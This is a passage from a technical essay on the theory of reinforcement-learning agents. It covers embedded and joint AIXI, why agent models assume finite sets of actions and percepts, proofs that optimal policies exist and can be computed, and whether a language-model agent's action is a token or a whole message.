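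$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI then plans with the max-and-sum formula. A hypothesis gains weight for predicting both the agent's past actions and its percepts well, so joint AIXI is an evidential agent.

The agent's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so none of the hypotheses describes its behaviour correctly. That makes it difficult to prove anything useful about its future actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

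The main example is an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some incomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns to predict reliably that the reward will equal the action. The probability it assigns to the correct reward is infinitely often below 1 by at least some fixed amount, so the product of all these probabilities tends to zero.

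AIXI's own mixture does not have this problem. If the copying environment starts with a weight of a thousandth, the product of AIXI's predictions never falls below a thousandth, so the predictions must approach 1. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's, meaning there is no positive constant $c$ for which it gives every sequence at least $c$ times the probability that AIXI's mixture does. Proofs that a Bayesian agent learns usually depend on dominance.

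They also show that if one rescales the mixture's probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, the mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Without rescaling, the probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some hypotheses allow the sequence to end. This also explains the failure in the copying environment, where the original mixture keeps assigning probability to the interaction ending before the reward arrives, rather than to the wrong reward.

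Neither result settles how well joint AIXI would do. The positive result does not cover environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them. The negative result depends on an adversarial sequence of actions, which joint AIXI's own policy may never produce. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and that sequence is computable, so it does not cause the failure.

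Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that may themselves consult the device. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include agents like itself, so it can now predict its own actions. But it still has unlimited computing power. Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

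### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also include the agent's actions in its predictive model, mainly to study several agents that predict each other. They define a universe as a rule that gives probabilities for actions and percepts, so it describes the agent together with its environment. The agent has a mixture over universes and updates it after each of its own actions and each percept. The mixture contains a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given the action.

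Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential decision theory, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. In the charging example, the two software versions would be two universes, and the agent would choose the short charge.

Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI. The standard proof that Bayesian agents learn to predict each other requires each agent to give the truth some initial weight, called a grain of truth. Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses does not solve the problem. The new list changes what the first agent believes and does, so the second agent needs a new hypothesis about the first, and so on. The list has to include, from the start, the agents that act optimally when they use that same list. Meulemans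 and colleagues achieve this with reflective oracles, and also with a predictor of their own whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists.

If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents approach a situation in which each one's policy is nearly optimal given its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Two copies can then cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, which cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. The beliefs about similarity may still be wrong, and the agents must meet further conditions before their behaviour reflects how similar they really are.

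An agent that prefers simple hypotheses also starts out strongly inclined to believe that other agents resemble it. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one such program take little more than 1,000, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight.

Meulemans and colleagues leave the interface almost unchanged. They assume finite sets of actions, observations and rewards, and the agents all act at once and then receive their percepts. The mixture must give every action a positive probability after every history, for the same reason as in Everitt and colleagues' model. When the agent looks for its best response, it replaces the self-model with the policy it is evaluating. It might therefore predict that an engineer is about to edit its program and still plan as if it will follow its current policy afterwards. Radio signals would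 matter in this model only if they changed a recorded action or percept.

### When the undeclared channels are weak

One can defend the dualistic model as an idealisation that works well if the channels it leaves out between agent and environment are weak. The heat from a chess computer, for example, does not affect the game. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues wrote that machines that had to check and repair themselves were mostly space probes and robots in deadly places.

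To make this precise, we need a measure of weakness. For a given policy, compare the model's probabilities for the next action and percept with the true ones. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability of any event in a single step, after any history and under any policy. After $k$ steps the error is at most $k\delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a geometric discount $\gamma$, the model's value for any policy is then wrong by at most

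$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,k\,\delta=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The best policy in the model is therefore at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the actual best policy. With $\delta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 0.02. If the agent plans further ahead, the undeclared channels have to be weaker for the same guarantee. With $\gamma=0.999$, the bound rises to 2, which is useless because values lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ would have to be 0.00001 to bring it back to 0.02.

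The evolved radio shows why the phrase "under any policy" matters. Signals from a PC presumably make little difference to most arrangements of ten transistors, but the evolutionary algorithm found arrangements that depended on them. An engineer who measures a channel before training may therefore greatly underestimate its possible effect.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that embedded agents face several problems different in kind from AIXI's, so approximate solutions to AIXI's problem are not enough. Exact copies pose one such problem. If both robots at the charging point run the same deterministic program with the same inputs, the other robot chooses whatever the program outputs, short or long. A dualistic model has to give the other robot a fixed probability of choosing short, which is wrong by at least 0.5 for either the program that outputs short or the one that outputs long. The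 bound is then at least 1, so it guarantees nothing. Better shielding would not help, because the copies would make the same choice even in sealed rooms with no signal between them.

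## Why do the models assume finitely many percepts and actions?

Even Meulemans and colleagues, who include the agent in the universe it predicts, assume finite sets of actions and percepts. Authors usually state this assumption in a few lines, and their reasons differ.

Leike assumes finite sets for a technical reason: only finitely many deterministic policies then differ within the first $t$ steps, which Leike needs for optimal policies to exist. Leike also considers finite sets natural, because the agent then receives and sends only a finite amount of information at each step. Majeed makes the assumption "mostly for simplicity of exposition". He expects his results to extend to infinite and even continuous sets if one replaces sums with integrals, but thinks the extra formalities are not worth the trouble. Without finiteness, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) would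 have to use ε-optimal policies, and some of its theorems would hold only up to an error of ε.

Leike's second reason is about machines, but the others are mathematical and can be tested by going through the proof that an optimal policy exists. By this theorem, every environment has a deterministic optimal policy if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

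### Counting policies

A deterministic policy for the heater has to choose on or off after every possible history. In a run of two steps, there is one history before the first step and four before the second, because each of the two actions can be followed by either of two percepts. That makes five choices with two options each, so there are $2^5=32$ policies. A third step adds 16 histories, which gives $2^{21}$ policies, or about 2.1 million. For ten steps, the number of policies has more than 100,000 digits.

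In general, with $n$ actions and $p$ possible percepts after each action, the number of policies for $m$ steps is

$$n^{N},\qquad N=1+np+(np)^2+\dots+(np)^{m-1}$$

Many of these policies behave identically. A policy that starts with "on" never acts after a history that starts with "off", so its choices there make no difference. If we ignore those choices, the heater has 8 policies for two steps and 128 for three.

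If the run has a last step, counting is enough to prove the theorem, since a finite list of values has a largest member. This argument fails if either set is infinite, because infinitely many actions give infinitely many options for the first choice, and infinitely many percepts give infinitely many possible histories before the second choice.

Even with finitely many percepts and actions, an endless run has infinitely many possible histories, and so infinitely many policies. An infinite set of values may have no largest member, as with 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so the proof for endless runs has to show that the policies' values do have one.

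### The proof for endless runs

Lattimore and Hutter define a distance between policies. If $T$ is the first step at which two policies choose differently after some history, their distance is $e^{-T}$. Two heater policies that first differ at step 3 are about 0.05 apart, and two that first differ at step 11 are about 0.00002 apart. The proof has four steps.

1. For any distance, finitely many policies come within that distance of all the others. Take $e^{-3}$ as an example, and sort the heater's policies by what they do in the first two steps. This gives 32 groups. Two policies in the same group differ at step 3 at the earliest, so they are at most $e^{-3}$ apart. One policy from each group is therefore enough. For $e^{-4}$ one needs about 2.1 million policies, and for smaller distances many more, but always a finite number.

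2. If the members of a sequence of policies get arbitrarily close to each other, the sequence converges to a policy. After any given history, all the policies from some point in the sequence onwards choose the same action. The limit is the policy that takes this action. Mathematicians call a space compact if it has the properties in steps 1 and 2.

3. Policies that are close together have similar values. Suppose two policies agree for the first 50 steps. By the product formula, they give every 50-step history the same probability, so their expected rewards are the same up to then. With a discount of 0.9, everything after step 50 carries $0.9^{50}$ of the weight, or about 0.5 per cent. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, the two values differ by at most about 0.005. The value is therefore a continuous function of the policy.

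4. A continuous function on a compact space attains a maximum. For the heater one can see this directly. Let $V^*$ be the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds, and take a sequence of policies whose values approach $V^*$. Infinitely many of them make the same first choice, because there are only two options. Infinitely many of those also make the same choices at the second step, and so on. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that makes all these shared choices. For every $m$, there are policies with values arbitrarily close to $V^*$ that agree with $\pi^*$ for the first $m$ steps. The value of $\pi^*$ is therefore at most $0.9^m$ below $V^*$. This is true for every $m$, so the value of $\pi^*$ is exactly $V^*$.

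Policies that choose at random cannot do better, because the value of a random policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones.

The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal from the start of the run. Leike points out that such a policy also takes optimal actions after every history it can reach, but that an ε-optimal policy may not remain ε-optimal after each of them. A policy within 0.001 of the optimum at the start might earn nothing after a history with probability 0.001.

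### What each half of the assumption does

A shorter proof of compactness uses Tychonoff's theorem that a product of compact spaces is compact, however many factors it has. A policy consists of one choice of action for each history, so the set of policies is a product with one copy of the action set for each history. The action set is finite and therefore compact, so the set of policies is compact too.

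Tychonoff's theorem also applies directly to random policies. A random policy for the heater assigns each history a probability of "on" in the interval from 0 to 1, which is compact. Lattimore and Hutter's distance doesn't work for random policies, because two policies that switch the heater on at the first step with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5001 would be as far apart as two policies can be.

The two proofs also differ in what they require of the percepts. Suppose the first percept can be any whole number, and policy $k$ switches the heater on at the second step only if that number was $k$. Any two of these policies first differ at step 2, so they are $e^{-2}$ apart. No finite set of policies comes close to all of them, so Step 1 of the proof fails. But after any particular first percept, all but one of the policies leave the heater off at step 2. The sequence therefore converges on each history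 separately, which is the sense of convergence used with Tychonoff's theorem, to the policy that never switches the heater on at that step. The values also converge, because the probability that the first percept is $k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows.

So the theorem still holds if the percepts form an infinite list. Lattimore and Hutter's own set-up in a sense includes infinitely many percepts, since the reward can be any real number from 0 to 1. But they also assume that the history and the action determine the reward, so only finitely many histories of each length can occur in a given environment.

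The assumption of finitely many actions matters more than the assumption of finitely many percepts. Let $V^*(h,a)$ be the least upper bound on the value the agent can get after history $h$ if it takes action $a$ first. With finitely many actions, at least one action maximizes $V^*(h,a)$. A policy that always takes such an action is optimal after every history. For every $m$, its first $m$ choices lose no value, and with a geometric discount the later steps carry only $\gamma^m$ of the weight, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

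With finitely many percepts, the average over the next percept is an ordinary sum, and there are only finitely many histories of each length. If the percepts form an infinite list, the average becomes an infinite series, which converges because the probabilities add up to 1 and no value exceeds 1. If they form a continuum, the average becomes an integral, and one must also check that the integral is well defined. Majeed's reason for the assumption therefore applies fairly well to percepts.

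If the percept includes the reward, finitely many percepts also means finitely many rewards. Majeed argues that one can round rewards down to multiples of a small number ε with a loss of the order of ε. With ε = 0.01, there are 101 possible rewards. A value is a weighted average of rewards, so rounding lowers the value of any given behaviour by less than 0.01.

However, rewards can also carry information. Suppose a reward of 0.501 means that the left lever will give a reward of 1 next and the right lever 0, while 0.502 means the opposite. If both round to 0.50 and are equally likely, the agent has to guess, and its expected next reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Majeed's argument therefore also requires that the agent does not use the digits that rounding removes, or that it can get the same information from the observation.

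### When there is no best policy

With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the actions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action $n$ always pays $1-1/n$. Action 2 pays 0.5, action 100 pays 0.99, and every action pays less than the next. An agent can get as close to 1 as it likes but cannot reach it. Step 1 of the proof fails here because the policies "always 1", "always 2", "always 3" and so on all start with different actions, so no infinite group of them shares a first action.

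Replacing sums with integrals does not solve this problem, which is that there is no maximum. Majeed says that continuous sets usually need extra structure, such as smoothness, but a condition that determines whether an optimal policy exists is more than a matter of exposition. Leike's first reason is better here, though finiteness is sufficient rather than necessary. Adding a single action that pays exactly 1 gives the set a best action, even though it is still infinite. Leike suggests that one might relax the assumption to compact sets.

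How much this matters depends on what the theorem is used for. An agent that always chooses action 100 gets within 0.01 of the best possible value, which would be good enough for most purposes. Lattimore and Hutter are right that ε-optimal policies are the natural replacement for optimal ones.

Without discounting, finite sets of percepts and actions do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1. The agent receives a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and if that happens at step $t$, the reward is $1-1/t$. Because rewards are not discounted, it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal.

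The space of policies is compact in this example, because there are only two actions and the actions taken so far determine each reward. The proof fails at step 3 instead. The policies "wait until step 10", "wait until step 100" and so on converge to "wait forever". Their values approach 1, but the value of "wait forever" is 0, so value is not a continuous function of the policy.

With a discount, there is again a best policy. If the discount is 0.9, taking action 1 at step $t$ earns a weighted reward of $0.9^t(1-1/t)$, before dividing by the total weight. This is 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the best policy is to take action 1 at step 4.

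Lattimore and Hutter also allow weights with an infinite sum, provided that the expected weighted reward still to come tends to zero under every policy. They state that an optimal policy exists under this condition, but Wyeth and Hutter's example is a counterexample. A policy that takes action 1 at step 1,000 earns nothing afterwards, and a policy that never takes it never earns anything. The condition therefore holds for every policy, but there is no optimal one. The value is continuous only if the reward still to come shrinks at a common rate for all policies, which the condition does not guarantee. Weights with a finite sum provide a common rate, so the theorem still holds in the usual case.

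Wyeth and Hutter generalize the theorem by replacing the discounted sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. A utility function is continuous if, for any endless history, the gap between the best and worst utility still possible after its first $n$ steps shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Discounting is not the only way to make the distant future matter little. The utility function in their example is not continuous, because someone who has waited for $n$ steps can still end up with nothing or with almost 1, however large $n$ is.

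The weights must also stay consistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop for a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At each step, it cares only about that step and the next. At the first step, its optimal plan is to stop at the second. At the second, its optimal plan is to stop at the third. This repeats at every step, so the agent never stops and gets no reward.

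One remedy is for the agent to treat its future selves as other players in a game and look for a policy from which no single self wants to deviate. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists. They find one for each game that ends after a fixed number of steps, use compactness again to get a convergent sequence of these policies, and take its limit. The stopping example has two such policies. One would stop at any odd step and earns 1/2, and the other would stop at any even step and earns 2/3.

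### What a program can calculate

Finite sets also help with finding an optimal policy, which a proof that one exists does not show how to do. If a program can calculate the environment's probabilities and the discount weights to any accuracy, it can list all histories up to a given length and evaluate the max-and-sum formula, because every maximum and sum has finitely many terms.

With a discount of 0.9, the steps after the next 66 carry less than 0.1 per cent of the weight. If an agent looks 66 steps ahead and takes the action that seems best, the best value it can still reach is therefore at most 0.001 below the optimum. It may make an error of this size at every step, but later errors count for less, so the total loss is at most

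$$0.001\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=0.01$$

This policy is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01. The calculation is finite but may be enormous, since the heater has about $5\times10^{39}$ histories of 66 steps. The heater is an MDP with two states, so 66 × 2 × 2 = 264 averages give the same answer.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a computable environment has a computable ε-optimal policy if the environment's probabilities add up to 1 at every step. In the proof, a program estimates the value of each action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice then loses at most ε, but the total loss can be larger. If ε is 0.1 and the discount is 0.9, giving up a reward of 0.9 lowers the value by only 0.09, because one step has a tenth of the total weight. The estimates could miss this loss at every step, for a total loss of 0.9. The result is still correct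 because the program can make its estimates more accurate.

This method fails if there are infinitely many actions. After a program has evaluated the first million actions, the next one could still be far better, so the program may be unable to find an ε-optimal policy even though one exists. Infinitely many percepts are easier to handle. The program can add up the probabilities of the percepts until they reach 0.999, for example, and ignore the rest, which can change an average by at most 0.001.

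Exactly optimal policies are harder to compute than ε-optimal ones because of ties. If *on* is better than *off* by any amount, sufficiently accurate estimates will eventually show it. If the two are equally good, the estimates get closer forever, and the program can never distinguish the tie from a very small difference. It can choose *off* by default and switch to *on* if the estimates show that *on* is better. With two actions, it then changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is correct, but it may never be able to confirm that the answer is final. Leike and Hutter call a function limit computable if a program's successive answers converge to the correct one.

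AIXI is incomputable even with finitely many percepts and actions. For any fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table, so there is a program that prints it. But no single program can produce the table for every lifetime, and none can compute AIXI's choices in an endless run. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction, using an environment with only two possible percepts.

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Then we could write an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 forever. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive initial weight, say one in a million. If AIXI does what the program predicts, it receives 0 at every step. The environment assigns these rewards probability 1, so Bayes' rule never lowers its weight, and AIXI always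 expects at least a millionth from deviating. But AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below a millionth. It then deviates, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

The difficulty comes from the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture that eventually stop producing percepts. No program can identify all of these in advance, so a program can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below but cannot determine how close its estimates are.

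Whether AIXI can be approximated by a limit-computable agent also depends on how value is defined. Hutter's original definition for endless runs counts only the rewards from histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the interaction continue without further rewards. An agent that uses the original definition chooses the tiny reward. For at least one choice of programming language, even an ε-optimal version of AIXI under this definition is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter therefore prefer a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the interaction later ends, and under which an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable.

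## Are the percepts and actions of real machines finite?

A best policy may not exist if the set of actions is infinite, so it matters whether real machines have finite sets. A machine controlled by a digital computer has finitely many percepts and actions. The warehouse robot's camera has a fixed number of pixels, and a converter turns the light at each pixel into one of, say, 256 levels. A 12-bit converter turns each of the software's commands into one of 4,096 voltages. Even software that calculates a command as a 64-bit number chooses from at most $2^{64}$ numbers, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Time is also discrete for such a machine. Leike grants that dividing a robot's interaction into steps may seem unnatural because the world changes continuously, but notes that a robot's electronic components work at discrete frequencies anyway.

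This argument covers only the signals that enter and leave the software. If the engineer draws the boundary at the robot's body, the actions are forces on the floor, and worn gears may turn the same voltage into slightly different forces. A simple mechanical thermostat has no converter. For these cases, one can appeal to physics. Leike cites Bekenstein (1981) for the claim that a system with finite volume and finite average energy can contain only a finite amount of information, and Margolus and Levitin (1998) for the claim that it can change state only finitely many times per second. A thermostat could then distinguish only finitely many temperatures, even if temperature varies continuously.

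Leike uses these two results to argue that the environment is computable, which is a different claim from the finiteness assumption. That assumption requires one finite set that contains every percept the agent will ever receive. A machine that keeps adding sensors and memory could be finite at every moment and still have no such set. The physical limits do support the assumption for a robot with a fixed body and electronics.

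Researchers nevertheless describe many action sets as continuous. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the action sets of reinforcement learning environments into finite ones, continuous ones, and a third group that includes text. On a digital computer, the "continuous" actions also come from a finite list, so the label mostly reflects how the agent's program chooses them. When there are only a few actions, a neural network can output a probability for each, but for a motor it typically outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve.

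### Finite but not small

A typical input for an agent that plays Atari games is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. Each of the 7,056 pixels has 256 possible levels, so there are $256^{7056}$ possible images, or about $10^{16{,}992}$. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ possible replies of 1,000 tokens.

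Most of these images and replies will never occur. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, so Leike calculates that it has at most $256^{128}$ states, or about $10^{308}$, and adds that most of them are unreachable. If the memory determines what is on the screen, at most about $10^{308}$ of the $10^{16{,}992}$ images can appear.

The theorem that an optimal policy exists still applies, because its proof requires only that the sets be finite, however large they are. So for any fixed way of rewarding replies of up to 1,000 tokens, there is a best reply.

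Finding the best reply by listing all of them is infeasible. A computer checking a billion billion replies per second since the Big Bang would have covered only about $4\times10^{35}$ of them. Evaluating the max-and-sum formula would take even longer, because it also requires going through every possible percept after every action.

Some theorems apply at these sizes but become uninformative. Leike reports a guarantee by Auer and colleagues for learning in an MDP where every state remains reachable. Compared with the optimal policy, the agent loses a total reward over $t$ steps of at most about

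$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $d$ is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to the other in the most distant pair. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent cannot lose more than $t$ in any case, so the guarantee is useful only once $t$ exceeds $d^2S^2A$. The heater has two states, two actions and $d=2$, so this threshold is 32 steps. If every possible image counts as a state, $S^2$ alone is about $10^{33{,}985}$. Agents that learn from images therefore have to generalise from the images they have seen to new ones.

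### Is an action a token or a message?

A language-model agent writes a message, which may include a tool call (a request to another program, such as a calendar or a search engine). The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the agent then writes its next message. One can treat either each token or each whole message as an action.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, treats each token as an action when a model solves a mathematics problem in a single reply, and each complete message as an action when the model uses tools. In the first case, the state is the text so far. In the second, the environment is a POMDP, since the model does not observe everything that affects the tools' outputs. *Stratagem* (2026) also treats complete messages as actions, on the grounds that a meaningful unit of reasoning spans many tokens and that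 a single final reward is difficult to attribute to thousands of them.

Whether the action set is finite depends on whether an action is a whole text or a single token. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) defines the set of text actions as $\mathcal{V}^*$, all finite sequences of tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The vocabulary is finite, but $\mathcal{V}^*$ is infinite because there is no longest text. If a grader gives a reply of $n$ tokens a reward of $1-1/n$, there is no best reply. Treating each token as an action makes the action set finite, but without discounting, the agent still always does better by writing one more token, like the agent in Wyeth and Hutter's example that always gains by waiting. Real systems limit the length of a message, so only finitely many messages are possible under either definition of an action.

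*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) argues for choosing one token at a time because this involves only $|\mathcal{V}|\times l$ options, whereas there are $|\mathcal{V}|^l$ messages of length $l$. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of $10^5$, this is $10^8$ options instead of $10^{5{,}000}$. The smaller number is somewhat misleading, because to pick the best next token, the agent has to know how good the message so far would be with each possible token added. Each choice is manageable, but there are $10^{4{,}995}$ possible beginnings before the last token, and the agent has to estimate the value of beginnings it has never seen.

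### One episode, counted both ways

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a meeting room is free on Friday at three. Before the agent starts, its chance of success is 0.6. It first looks up the wrong day, then corrects itself.

| Message | Tokens | What happens next | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar call for Thursday | 40 | calendar returns Thursday's bookings | 0.5 |
| Calendar call for Friday | 30 | calendar returns Friday's bookings | 0.9 |
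| Answer to the user | 10 | answer is correct, reward 1 | 1 |

The text that the calendar returns is a percept, so its tokens do not count as actions. The two descriptions compare as follows.

| | Each token is an action | Each message is an action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 80 | 3 |
| Options at each step | 100,000 | $10^{200}$, $10^{150}$ and $10^{50}$ for messages of these lengths |
| Possible sequences of messages of these lengths | $10^{400}$ | $10^{400}$ |
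| Weight of the final reward at the first step, with a discount of 0.95 per step | 0.017 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the same discount has very different effects depending on whether the actions are tokens or messages. With tokens as actions, it also gives a long message a lower value than a short one that achieves the same thing. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) shows that naively calculating value token by token is not equivalent to optimising the whole message. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a training method that uses both descriptions, applies no discount between tokens and a discount of 0.95 between messages.

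Real episodes can be much longer. Zhang cites a set-up for software engineering tasks in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

The descriptions also differ in how they assign credit for the result to individual actions. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares an episode's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task and gives every token in the episode the same credit. If this episode did better than the others, training would encourage the call for Thursday as much as the call for Friday.

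One can instead credit each message with the change in the chance of success, which gives −0.1, +0.4 and +0.1. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value before each message. They argue that this is easier to learn than a value for every token, because the text grows by one token at a time within a message but by a whole block of tool output after it, and these irregular steps make a token-level critic less accurate. However, all 40 tokens of the first message get −0.1, including those that correctly selected the calendar.

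With a perfect critic for tokens, "Thursday" would get −0.1 and the other 39 tokens zero. Chen and colleagues estimate both kinds of credit. They give each token the credit of its message, plus the difference between the token's own credit and the average over the message. In the first message the average is −0.1/40 = −0.0025, so "Thursday" gets −0.1 − 0.0975 = −0.1975 and every other token gets −0.0975. The mistake now counts about twice as much as the rest, though the harmless tokens still share the blame. (The example uses only the immediate change in value. Chen and colleagues' settings also count later changes, which makes the credit from a single episode noisier.)

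In tests by Chen and colleagues with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this combination had a higher average success rate than either kind of credit alone, on both simulated household tasks and a simulated shopping website. The averages come from three runs of each trained model with different random seeds, so they do not show how much the results would vary with repeated training. Chen and colleagues gave the token part a weight from 0.25 to 3, depending on the benchmark. Both levels seem to contain useful information, but how to balance them probably depends on the task.

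Neither level helps if the record leaves out something important. In one of Zhang's examples, the agent's action always matches a hidden coin toss, and the reward is always 1. The record then fits both a world in which action 1 is better on average than action 0 and a world in which it is worse, so no method can determine from the text, actions and rewards alone which action deserves more credit.

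### Which part of the text reaches the environment?

A model's message often contains reasoning as well as tool calls, and no tool receives that reasoning. *Stratagem* treats it as part of the action, while *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as happening inside the agent. In the latter, the agent operates a phone through a finite interface like that of Abel and colleagues. The model can write any sequence in $\mathcal{V}^*$, and a fixed program called a parser extracts the command from it. Infinitely many texts can therefore lead to the same command, but the action set is finite as long as the set of commands is.

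*ProgAgent* (2026) moves the boundary differently. Its actions are tool actions and replies, but the agent can write a short program that calls several tools and prints only the results it needs. In the meeting-room example, one program could look up every day of the week and print only the free afternoons. The episode then has fewer steps, and each percept is shorter because the raw bookings never reach the model.

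In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a step is one call that the environment answers, and each episode has a fixed maximum number of calls. The method generates simulated tasks, such as managing a shop's stock, from mathematical problems with known solutions. Some tasks allow calls that only reveal information, such as part of a hidden demand table, but these also count towards the limit. If the sets of possible calls and answers are finite, such a task has finitely many possible histories, though there can be far too many to list.

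In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generate test environments for agents that read emails, call online services and work with files. They reject describing an environment by its states, and call the state space of such an agent "effectively infinite" because messages, tool outputs and past conversations can be combined without any obvious limit. But the implementation is finite, since the services are simulated and the environment's state is the content of a few databases in a computer's memory.

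These two claims are compatible if "effectively infinite" means too many to list. The theorem about optimal policies would still apply to the finite implementation, but it would not help anyone build or test an agent. ClawEnvKit therefore describes an environment by a task in plain language, a set of tools with a log of every call, and rules for scoring the result. A language model can write such a description without working out all the transitions between states. Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments this way for about $80. The scoring uses the log as well as the agent's final text, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent.

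### Screenshots and clicks

The phone agent of Beechey and colleagues receives screenshots and an instruction, and responds with actions such as clicking or dragging at given coordinates. It has far more possible screenshots than possible clicks or drags. For a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel, the number of possible screenshots has about 18.7 million digits, but there are only 2,592,000 places to click. There are about $6.7\times10^{12}$ possible drags, since each has a start and an end.

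A program could list all the clicks, but trying them at one per second would take 30 days for a single screen. Many clicks would also change the screen or do something irreversible, such as sending a message. Most clicks are equivalent, however. For example, a button of 100 by 100 pixels covers 10,000 positions that all do the same thing. An agent that recognises the button has far fewer options to consider, but it has to learn from the image which positions are equivalent.

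The agent can also open an app by name or type text directly. Beechey and colleagues added these actions to make training more efficient. If the typed text has no maximum length, the action set is infinite. The agent could produce any text without the typing action by tapping the keys of the on-screen keyboard one at a time, since each tap is one of the 2,592,000 clicks.

### When someone adds a tool

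The set of tools is often not fixed. In *EnvACE* (2026), each task comes with its own tools. If a task needs a service that does not exist yet, ClawEnvKit can write one, test it and, once the user confirms it, add it to a library for later tasks. Someone might also connect a courier service to an office agent while it is working. One could object that this gives the agent a new action, so no fixed set of actions describes it.

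If all the tools are known in advance, Majeed's single large set of actions solves the problem. But nobody can list the tools that people will invent over the next ten years, and if there is no limit to their number, the large set is infinite.

A better reply is to define the actions by a fixed alphabet rather than a fixed list of tools. The name of a new tool and the arguments of a call are text, which the agent could already write before the tool existed. For example, a call to a courier service may return an error message on Monday and book a courier on Tuesday, after someone has connected the service. The environment's response has changed, but the set of actions has not. The general definition of an environment allows this, because a percept can depend on the whole history. The description of the new tool also arrives as text, so the set of percepts can stay the same too. If a call is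 too long for one message, the agent can write it to a file in several parts, provided it has a tool for that.

This reply preserves the finiteness assumption, but it doesn't explain why an agent would try a new tool. Before the tool was added, calling it reliably returned "unknown tool", so an agent that learns only from its own experience has good reason not to call it again. The agent needs to understand the new tool's description, and a fixed alphabet does not provide that understanding.

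A fixed alphabet also limits how much the agent can express per second. A token chosen from 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a model that writes 50 tokens per second sends at most 830 bits per second. A robot arm with seven joints, each of which needs a 16-bit command a thousand times per second, requires 112,000 bits per second. The agent could spell out every command, but it would need more than two minutes to write one second of movement. It could control the arm in real time only through another program that turns a short instruction, such as "pick up the box", into commands for the joints.

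## Which results survive when percepts or actions are infinite in number?

Every signal that a digital robot sends or receives comes from a finite set, but engineers usually treat a motor command or a temperature as a real number because equations are easier to handle than tables with millions of entries. Suppose the heater's thermometer reading really can be any real number, and its power setting can be any number from 0 to 1. Some theorems about finite interfaces still hold for this heater, while others need extra conditions or become false.

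### What follows from a reading of exactly 19 degrees?

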